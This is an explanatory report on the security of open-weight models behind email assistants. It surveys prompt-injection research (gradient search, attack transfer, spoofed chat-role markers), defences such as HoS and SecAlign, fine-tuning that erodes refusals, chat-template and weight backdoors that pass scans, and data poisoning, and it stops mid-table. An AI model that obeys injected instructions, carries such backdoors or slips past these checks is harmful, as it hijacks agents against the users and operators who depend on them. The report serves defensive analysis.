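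Hall and colleagues note that norms for disclosing AI flaws are still developing and that uncertain, inconsistent policies put researchers who look for them at risk. Security researchers went through decades of similar conflict before many companies set up bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers' terms of service either restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside tests. They suggest a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest. Testing downloaded weights at home doesn't require an account that the developer could close.

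Much of the best attack data is shared privately. Dziemian and colleagues gave the UK and US government AI institutes everything from the arena, but the participating labs didn't receive the attacks on each other's closed models. The arena's results suggest that the attacks should have been shared more widely. The organisers took 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Anthropic could train against those attacks, but a developer who never received them might not learn of the weakness until someone exploited it.

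The organisers chose to publish 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models, which avoided giving attackers anything new to use against closed services. However, anyone can now download working attacks on a model that nobody can recall. Developers and operators of open models can learn from the same examples, and publication may have been the only way for Alibaba, which wasn't a participating lab, to get any.

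### What European law requires of a publisher

Two European Union laws affect whether someone who publishes a model's weights, but doesn't run the model for anyone, must repair them. Neither law contains a general duty to make published weights resistant to hostile emails.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats a company that releases a general-purpose model as its provider, even if the company only publishes the model as a file. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to businesses that build on the model. Neither duty applies if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, unless it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Abraham and Bucknall complain that rules of this kind refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a provider must disclose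 a change or retest the model.

Open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption under the EU AI Act. Their providers must run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. But "systemic" means harm on the scale of the whole EU market, so one company's hijacked email assistant would rarely qualify. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The publisher of an open-weight model could take down its download page, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

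The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, comes closer to a duty to patch. It requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must begin reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

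It is unclear how well the law fits a weights file, because it defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. The law also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as a business, though a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption.

The duty falls more clearly on a company that builds an email assistant around downloaded weights and sells it as software, because that company is the manufacturer. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and address the problem in its own product. It could change the prompt, add a filter or switch to another model without waiting for the developer of the weights. A business that builds the same assistant only for its own staff sells no product, so no manufacturer is legally responsible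 for the assistant as a whole, and the business has to arrange its own repairs.

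## What attackers gain from holding the weights

Holding the weights seems to help an attacker most when a model is hard to fool without them. In 2025 and 2026, black-box attackers, who could see only a system's outputs, beat most of the defences that researchers tested, so the weights could add little. The clearest exception is a well-defended open-weight model against which a black-box attack succeeded about 10% of the time, while an attack that used the weights succeeded at least half the time.

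Someone who downloads the email assistant's backend gains four advantages. They can calculate which changes to an email would make the model more likely to make a particular tool call. They can practise on an exact copy with nobody watching. They know how software formats messages for the model. And when an email works on their copy, they can try it on every agent with the same backend.

### Gradient search

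Whoever wrote Nate's note had to guess which wording would work. An attacker with the weights can have a program search for it. Let y be the tool call the attacker wants, s the text the attacker controls and x everything else in the model's context. The program looks for the s that minimises

−log P(y | x, s).

An attacker who has the weights can use gradient search to look for the text most likely to trigger the tool call they want. Developers train a model by calculating a gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would affect the output. Gradient search keeps the weights fixed and calculates how changes to the input would affect the output. An attacker without the weights has to try each change to see what it does.

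In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradient search to find short strings of gibberish that made chatbots answer forbidden requests. Some strings found on open models also worked on closed ones. Later results suggest this doesn't happen reliably. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a string found on the open-weight Vicuna-7B worked 82% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why it shared a weakness with GPT-3.5.

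Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 adversarial suffixes for each of four small open models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to fool, transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than Qwen's transferred to Llama. The suffixes that transferred best pushed a model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to refusing requests. This effect may matter less for an email assistant, since a model wouldn't normally refuse to send an email.

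Gradient search has also been slow. Zou's method took 500 rounds of 512 trials, 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token string. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) called gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly with text.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence called HoS into the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and tests it with two attacks. In the black-box attack, a second language model learned by trial and error to write injections. The white-box attack used a gradient search that GPT-5.6 Sol had spent 50 rounds improving against HoS. The researchers ran both attacks with the same 100 goals against the HoS model, the original model and a version with an older defence called SecAlign.

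| | No added defence | SecAlign | HoS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest black-box success rate | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Calculations per goal for the white-box attack to reach 50% | about 0.9 × 10^16 | about 0.9 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^16 |

HoS roughly tripled the computation needed for the white-box attack, to 3 × 10^16 calculations, but a single data-centre GPU can do that many in minutes. Having the weights therefore raised attackers' success rate against HoS from 10% to at least 50%. When the model had no added defence, attackers already succeeded 97% of the time without the weights, so having them could hardly have raised that rate.

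The comparison probably overstates how much the weights help an attacker. The gradient search ran separately for each goal and counted as a success if any string it found worked, while the black-box attacker did no such search. When the black-box attacker trained directly against HoS, only 3.2% of its practice attempts succeeded, so it had few successes to learn from. A better black-box attacker might have narrowed the gap.

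### Practising in private

A real attacker usually can't watch the target company's assistant at work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that such an attacker has to develop attacks on a stand-in model and hope they also work on the target. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can develop the attacks on that same model. The attacker can also read all of the model's written reasoning, whereas OpenAI hides the reasoning of its Atlas browser agent from outsiders.

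An attacker who can practise on a close copy of the target can discard the emails that fail before sending any. In the prompt injection arena, only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. But when the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, at least half worked again. After practising, an attacker could therefore send one email with roughly an even chance of success, instead of sending 200 and risking that someone notices.

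The arena's contestants did this without any weights, though outside a contest the developer of a closed model might notice.

An attacker who has downloaded the email assistant's exact backend still has to guess the rest of the agent, including its memory system, instructions and filters. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and then tried them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell only from 80% to 70% with one memory system, but from 85% to zero with another.

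### How far attackers get without weights

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence, and broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

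They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, which was designed to stop jailbreaks. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attacker model that learned from the system's responses succeeded 98% of the time. The other attacks used similar trial and error, automated searches that repeatedly rewrote promising text, or human attackers.

One defence repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Fixed attacks got past prompt defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the hostile action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model was still trying to fulfil that request.

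Knowing how a defence works can also help attackers. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked beat it 95% of the time. Operators can keep the details of their defences secret whichever backend they use.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending emails wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take. When they attacked filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence score for whether a message was hostile.

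They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on each task. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li, 2024) reported a similar gap, with people beating defences more than 70% of the time and automated attacks beating them less than 10% of the time. But those people could converse with the model, which someone who plants a single email usually can't do.

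By September 2026, automated attackers could beat strong closed models too. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections, using only the public interfaces of the models it attacked. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra, every attempt failed, so it learned nothing. They then trained it against GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn. With ten tries per test case, it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

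The intermediate models had to be difficult enough targets. When the attacker went from GPT-5-nano to Terra without training on Luna, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases. When it started with the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, its success rate against Luna was 1.4% rather than 87.5%.

### Can attackers practise on an open model and attack a closed one?

The arena's organisers tested how well attacks transfer between models. They took up to nine of the contest's successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on the 13 models from the contest and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models that couldn't read images were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks.

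The table shows how often attacks that had worked on one model worked on others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that fooled the most resistant model also worked on many others, but attacks that fooled a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to fool a weak model, while fooling a well-trained one requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share.

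The exact percentages are less certain. As in the contest, each attack ran once per model and without providers' filters. The Opus figures rest on 44 attacks from a minority of scenarios, which may have been easier to attack on every model. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same one-way pattern. Of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also led to a hijacking on other models, and 88.8% did on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest one.

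Shilov and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between an open and a closed model. An attacker model trained on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. Training on a better-defended version of GPT-OSS-20B raised this to 6%, compared with 36% for an attacker trained on Luna itself. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B.

An attacker who wants to hijack an assistant running on a strong closed model therefore gains little by practising on a weak open one. It makes more sense to practise on the closed model and then attack agents with open backends. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because none of these experiments needed the closed model's weights.

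That may change as open-weight models become harder to fool, because they will also become better practice targets. Yin and colleagues had to train their attacker on Luna through OpenAI's interface, where OpenAI could have noticed. An open-weight model as resistant as Luna might let attackers do that stage of training in private. They might still need access to Terra for the last stage, but they would begin it with an attacker that sometimes succeeded.

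Contestants in the arena also worked without gradients. Their attacks might transfer better than those that a gradient search tailors to one open model's weights. The strings in *TAO-Attack*, for example, transferred less well to most closed models than the contestants' attacks did.

### Published message formats

Before a model reads a message, the software around it adds markers that show whether the text comes from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool. Developers train models to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over anything in a tool's output, such as an email. People need to know these markers to run an open-weight model, so its developer publishes them.

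In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) used imitation markers to make hostile instructions inside tool outputs look like new messages from the user. Across six open models, this raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on one benchmark and from 15.13% to 45.90% on another. When they also framed the injection as a conversation in which the model had already agreed to help, the average on the second benchmark rose to 52.33%.

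Attackers can gain a lot from knowing a model's exact format. On the second benchmark, attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded 57% of the time when they used its own format, but at most 0.3% of the time when they used another model's. Grok-2's own format barely helped attackers, possibly because it separates speakers less clearly.

However, keeping its format secret doesn't reliably protect a closed model. On the same benchmark, using the format of the open-weight Qwen3 raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers may also learn something about a company's closed models from its open ones, since the format of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 raised the rate on Gemini to 20.2%. But on the first benchmark, attacks on Gemini succeeded less often with most of the borrowed formats than with plain text.

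An attacker who doesn't know which backend an assistant uses can combine several formats in one message. This worked better than plain text on all three models that Chang and colleagues tried.

An operator could remove anything that looks like a marker from incoming emails. But when Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in the markers, so that a simple filter would miss them, the attacks still worked better than plain text. The models seem to respond to text that merely resembles a marker, so removing exact copies isn't enough.

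### What defenders do with the same access

Defenders can use the weights to change how a model handles outside text. HoS, for example, does this through the model's attention heads, which control how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next word. The software labels the operator's and user's messages as trusted and tool outputs as untrusted, and learned settings in each head can then reduce the influence of untrusted text.

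For example, suppose a head gives equal attention to the user's request and Nate's note. If HoS multiplies the note's share by 0.1, the shares become 0.5 and 0.05, or about 91% and 9% after rescaling to total 100%. Other heads can still attend closely to the note, so the model can summarise it.

Shilov and colleagues added HoS to Llama-3.3-70B by training only 46,080 parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion. The best black-box attack then succeeded 1% of the time, down from 99%. On emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, the attack success rate fell from 2.1% to zero. But on one set of ordinary tasks without attacks, the model completed only 18.3%, down from 33.7%, which is a large loss for an operator whose assistant does similar work.

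Training against adaptive attacks also helps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen3-4B to resist injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time when the model was trained only on fixed attacks. Training on examples from an automated attacker reduced this to 17.5%. Teaching the model to reason about whether an action served the user's task, along with other changes to the training, reduced it to 7.5%. The final model also completed more ordinary tasks than the one trained only on fixed attacks.

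People with the weights can also build detectors that read a model's internal activity. Shilov and colleagues used small classifiers called probes to estimate whether GPT-OSS-20B was treating text as if the user had written it. Earlier research had found that attacks succeeded more often when this estimate was high for the injected text, and HoS lowered the estimate. Shilov's team used the probes to study the model, not to block emails, so it isn't clear how many attacks such a detector would stop.

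A model can become better at resisting injections but worse at reporting them. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% of hostile emails without HoS and 3% with it. When the researchers switched on only the settings that increased attention to untrusted text, it flagged 28%. An operator who relies on the assistant to warn users about attacks would need to test how often it reports them, separately from how well it resists them.

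Published weights also let researchers check each other's claims. Meta released a model trained with SecAlign, and fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then broke it 96% of the time with an automated search. Shilov and colleagues found that the model also often answered an example in the prompt instead of the real question. Adding one worked example to a maths test cut the model's score from 92.2% to 2.0%. They trained HoS on the same data and avoided most of this loss.

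The gradient attack on HoS is also useful to defenders. Someone who ran only the black-box test would have thought that attackers succeeded at most 10% of the time. A closed model's developer can run gradient attacks on it too, but customers have to trust the developer to do so and publish the results.

### One weakness behind many agents

An attacker who finds an email that fools one agent will want to use it on others. Suppose 1,000 companies run email assistants, and for each backend, there is a 1% chance that an attacker will find an email this month that reliably fools it. If every company uses a different backend, about ten will be vulnerable. If they all use the same one, there is a 99% chance that none will be and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be.

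The average is ten in both cases, but the shared backend risks a much larger disaster. It also attracts more attackers, because an attack found in one successful search could work 1,000 times, so the 1% is likely to rise. This applies equally to a closed model and to an open-weight model with its adapted copies.

Adapted copies don't always share the original's weaknesses. The attacker model that Shilov and colleagues trained on plain GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% of the time against that model, 27% against the version with SecAlign and 5% against the version with HoS. In the other direction, an attacker trained on the SecAlign version succeeded 97% of the time against the original. *Snare* (2026) found that gibberish strings almost never transferred, in either direction, between a base model and a copy trained to hinder gradient search.

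All of these copies had extra training meant to make them more secure. An operator who fine-tunes a model only to sort email can't assume that attacks that work on the original will fail on the fine-tuned version.

Moving every customer to a new version doesn't necessarily remove a shared weakness. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 until the attacker succeeded within ten tries in 82.3% of cases. Meta had reported that version 1.3 resisted injection better, but the same attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases without further training.

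Using different backends helps only if they have different weaknesses. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on Terra also worked against six other models without further training, succeeding in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases within ten tries. In the arena, one contestant wrote all 63 successful versions of the simulation template that worked on nine models.

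## What fine-tuning does to a backend's security

Fine-tuning can make a backend easier or harder to hijack. Training on ordinary data often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and may make it more likely to obey instructions in a hostile email. Training aimed at prompt injection stops most known attacks, but attackers who adapt to the defense still succeed. Someone who tampers with a model or its training data can also leave a backdoor that the operator's tests are unlikely to reveal.

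Suppose the operator of the email assistant downloads an open-weight model and trains it on 5,000 old emails to sort new ones as the staff would. The training could accidentally weaken the model's resistance to notes like Nate's. An outsider could also have planted something harmful in the model file or the training emails. Both possibilities would endanger the operator. A phisher who trains his own copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests poses a different problem, because the operator's copy doesn't change. Much of the research on fine-tuning measures refusals, which matter more for stopping the phisher than for protecting the operator.

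### How ordinary training weakens protections

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the replies in a set of examples more likely. If every example is about sorting mail, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping earlier behaviours, such as refusing to write malware or ignoring instructions inside an email. The same weights produce the old behaviours and the new one, so a change that improves the sorting can damage the earlier behaviours.

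Refusals seem especially easy to damage. Developers usually add them late in training, and *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites research showing that this late stage mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here is" instead of "I'm sorry" will often go on to answer it.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could seriously weaken a model's safeguards. According to *GradShield* (2026), a large body of evidence now shows that even harmless training data makes models refuse less, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

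*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports how fine-tuning affected three open-weight models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then made harmful requests without any tricks. The models' harmfulness scores rose substantially, to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22. When the researchers removed some of the weights before fine-tuning, the resulting scores were 32% to 88% lower.

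How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends on the training data. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), training on legal or cybersecurity material made models more likely to answer harmful prompts, while training on a set of harmless examples raised the success rates of such prompts by at most 2.5 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on general tests, so an operator who checks only whether the assistant still does its job could miss the weakened safeguards.

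*DataShield* (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3 8B and found that after harmless fine-tuning, the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but was more inclined to comply. That seems bad for an email assistant, because a hostile email succeeds when the model complies with it.

It's less clear that the result carries over to hijacking. A model can refuse to explain bomb-making by recognising the subject, but Nate's request for a confirmation email looks harmless, so the model has to recognise that Nate isn't the person it works for. Fine-tuning could damage one of these abilities without damaging the other. The studies above measured answers to harmful requests, so they give a reason to test fine-tuned models for hijacking but don't show how much more often it will happen.

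An operator can test the effect of fine-tuning by running the same hostile emails before and after, but it needs a lot of them. If 10 out of 200 work before and 18 out of 200 work after, the difference could easily be chance. If the counts are 50 and 90 out of 1,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall in the success rate is less informative, because saved attacks often stop working after any change to the model. The operator would need to search for new attacks on the fine-tuned copy before concluding that it is safer.

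### When the provider does the fine-tuning

Customers can fine-tune some closed models too. They upload examples, and the provider trains a private version without handing over its weights. This can cause the same accidental damage, although the provider can screen the examples and add some of its own.

Screening training data won't catch every attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a deliberate attack in which training on ten ordinary questions and answers, on topics such as building a birdhouse, substantially weakened refusals in small models. The data contained nothing harmful for a filter to find. Models that refused more reliably before the attack also kept more of their refusals after it.

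Li and colleagues tested whether a developer could make refusals survive fine-tuning by starting during the model's initial training. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits the training text into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage as safe or unsafe, and the label is inserted right after the passage. If the label is unsafe, the text ends there. The model therefore learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is unsafe.

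They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way and then fine-tuned it on school maths problems. For every model in the comparison, they mixed in about 30 examples from that model's earlier instruction training, which had included safety data. They also changed the chat format so that each reply began with a safety check.

With both aids, the new model complied with almost no harmful requests after the maths training, and with 7% after training on harmful examples. The two comparison models complied with more than 75% after the harmful training. But without either aid, the new model complied with 20.75% after the maths training and 79.5% after the harmful training.

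Li and colleagues conclude that protecting open models remains a challenge, because their developers can't control how people fine-tune or run them. This is a serious problem if the person fine-tuning a model wants to remove its refusals. The email assistant's operator wants to keep them, so it could itself add the 30 examples and change the format. The developer would need to publish suitable examples but wouldn't have to keep the weights secret.

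The study measured compliance with harmful requests and did not test how models respond to hostile emails. The safety labels cover categories such as violence, so a polite request to send a confirmation to a new address would probably pass as safe.

Cleaning the original training data isn't enough either. In a small artificial world of invented drugs, Li and colleagues removed every text that explained how to cause a harmful condition. The model could still work this out by reversing harmless facts, such as a drug's listed side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, 43.2% of harmful requests to it succeeded, compared with 2.2% for a model that had also learned to make safety checks.

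### Training a model to ignore injected orders

Fine-tuning can also directly teach a model not to follow instructions in outside text, such as an email. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of good and bad answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in some outside text, which contains "Omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad one is a history of yoga. The software puts outside text in a separate type of message, so the model can learn to ignore instructions there.

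For each answer, let R be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β log(R_good / R_bad)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the result is 0.69. If training makes the recipe twice as likely as before and the yoga answer a quarter as likely, R_good / R_bad is 8. With β at 0.1, the result falls to 0.59. Comparing each answer with the original model also discourages changes that have nothing to do with security.

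The training examples for an earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted instruction at the end of the outside text, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 6.2% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent jobs, compared with 59.8% before this training.

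Meta SecAlign fixes this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also trains on the original model's own answers rather than another model's. When Chen and colleagues used answers from GPT-5 instead, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% with the model's own. Small choices in the training data can therefore affect both how well a defence works and how useful the assistant remains.

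The table shows Llama 3.3 70B before and after Meta SecAlign training. WASP and InjecAgent also simulate agents, while SEP and AlpacaFarm test single requests.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| WASP: ordinary tasks completed | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0.5% |
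| SEP: attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm: gradient-search attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The large gain in ordinary AgentDojo tasks is unusual. The original Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating the same one, and the training happened to fix this. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is probably more typical. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

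The last row of the table is the most worrying, because an attacker with the weights could still find a working attack almost half the time. Even without the weights, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always broke Meta SecAlign. When it succeeded, it typically needed 37 tries, compared with 14 against the original Llama. Attackers needed a bit less than three times as many tries after the training, which is little protection if another try is almost free.

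People also beat Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used the model in some of their contest's scenarios, and at least one contestant succeeded in each of these. They don't report a separate human success rate for it.

Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful arena attacks that included at most nine per scenario for each model. It has 217 attacks against Meta's SecAlign model but only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. Given the limit of nine, contestants must have beaten the SecAlign model in at least 25 scenarios. Defensive training on an open-weight model clearly helps with familiar attacks, but it hasn't brought the SecAlign model close to the best closed models.

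Nasr and colleagues blame training on a fixed set of attacks, which teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else. *SecPO* (2026) instead searches for new injections during training, using up to 240 trials to find the most effective one against the model's current weights. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training has given image-recognition models meaningful resistance to attack. The approach is therefore promising, though some attacks still work against SecPO's model.

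Training a model to resist injections can also make it miss harmless content in outside material. *SecFid* measures security alongside fidelity, which is how well a model keeps and uses that content. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. Two Llama models with SecAlign scored 99.3% for security but only 71.0–73.9% for fidelity. For example, a good summary of a manager's email saying "please book a room for Tuesday" mentions the room, but an assistant that has learned to discard anything resembling an order might leave it out.

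*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note on the same research, points out that most evaluations check only whether the attack worked and whether the reply was still useful. Both checks could miss the lost message about the room.

Meta SecAlign did improve one related skill, rewriting commands without carrying them out. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the defended Llama did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. An operator would need to test the model on the jobs its assistant does.

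When the weights are published, operators can blend the original and defended weights to choose a balance between security and usefulness, without more training. They can also run the published recipe on their own fine-tuned model, since it needs only general examples and the model's own answers. That might restore protection that mail-sorting training had weakened, though they would have to repeat it after adopting a new checkpoint.

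### A backdoor that leaves the weights alone

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an open-weight model without training it. The model's chat template, a small program that marks who said what in a conversation, often comes in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) showed that someone can create a backdoor by altering the template and republishing the file. The model works normally until a user's message contains a certain phrase. The template then adds hidden instructions, which the model treats as having the highest authority.

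The tests covered 18 models from seven families. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models included a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, performance didn't measurably change. The method also let the attacker control agents' tools, and none of the injection defences in the two agent benchmarks stopped it.

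Those defences look for hostile text in what the model reads from outside. The template adds its instructions separately, so a filter on incoming email doesn't check them. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The scans mainly look for files that run harmful code when loaded, and the added instructions are plain text.

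Many operators could be exposed because they don't download models from the developer. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular format that includes the template. People often treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

The old argument for public code works quite well for this part of an open-weight model, because people can read a template even though they can't read weights. The harmful change in Fogel and colleagues' example was under ten lines, which a reader could easily miss in a long template but would find by comparing the template with the developer's original. The 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 different templates, so Hugging Face could realistically check them all. An operator can also replace the template in a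 downloaded file with the developer's own.

Customers of a closed model avoid this risk because strangers don't repackage the model before it reaches them. They still have to trust the provider's staff, whose templates they usually can't see.

### Backdoors that survive or wake up during fine-tuning

If an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model's weights, more training won't necessarily remove it. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model that gave wrong answers when a trigger appeared. Training on 1,000 clean examples reduced the attack's average success rate by only 1.79%. Adding reinforcement learning brought the reduction to 3.63%.

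Fine-tuning on harmless data can even switch on a backdoor. *All-in-One* (2026) tested this by tampering with Llama 3.1 8B and then training it on ordinary data, as an unsuspecting operator might. After training on programming examples, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 14% of tests and then disappeared. With Wikipedia text, it appeared in 71–93% of tests within 100 training steps and remained common after 1,500. The paper doesn't establish which data reliably triggers it.

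An operator could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then activate a hidden backdoor by fine-tuning the model on company email. The operator therefore needs to test the finished assistant as well as the original download.

### Poisoned training data

If an operator trains a model on someone else's data, an attacker may not need access to the model to compromise it. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model unwanted behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that clean data can make the poison work better. People often describe the danger as the share of the data that is poisoned, but this wrongly suggests that adding clean examples always helps.

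In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on them, and it never answered in German. They trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 normal lists for other users. This copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

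Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the first dataset, in which every request for numbers came from Michael, so the training couldn't separate the effect of his name from the effect of the task. It mostly linked the hidden habit to number lists, and the habit didn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed that number tasks don't normally go with the habit, which left Michael's name as the best explanation.

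Another experiment used old-fashioned bird names and didn't need a hidden signal from another model. Training on 600 poisoned examples made at most 10% of answers to Michael sound like they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples reduced the poison to less than 3% of the data but raised the share of such answers to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for a small Gemma model.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With only 100 in a training set of the same size, Gemma's rate was 7.7%. A few hundred poisoned examples may therefore be enough when a few dozen aren't, though the threshold will differ between models and tasks.

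A third experiment trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, a more dangerous behaviour than speaking German. The instructions in the examples openly asked for cheating, which is a common way to stop it from spreading. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under the same instructions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under normal instructions, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

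Someone building the email assistant could check a purchased dataset by training a test model on it, see nothing unusual, and then mix the dataset with the company's own mail. That mail could supply the contrast that makes the poison work. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, clean data of a completely different kind weakened the effect but didn't always remove it.

Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be safer, although the tester still wouldn't know which name or phrase to try. These experiments used small models and none involved a hijacked agent, so they show that separate checks can fail, but not how often this happens in practice. A customer who uploads poisoned data to a closed model's fine-tuning service could have the same problem.

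### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can establish

Software companies face similar attacks, in which someone tampers with a program before it reaches the customer. The methods they developed to check where a file came from also work on model files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A digital signature links that fingerprint to whoever holds a secret key. A provenance record describes the inputs and steps used to make the file.

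| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
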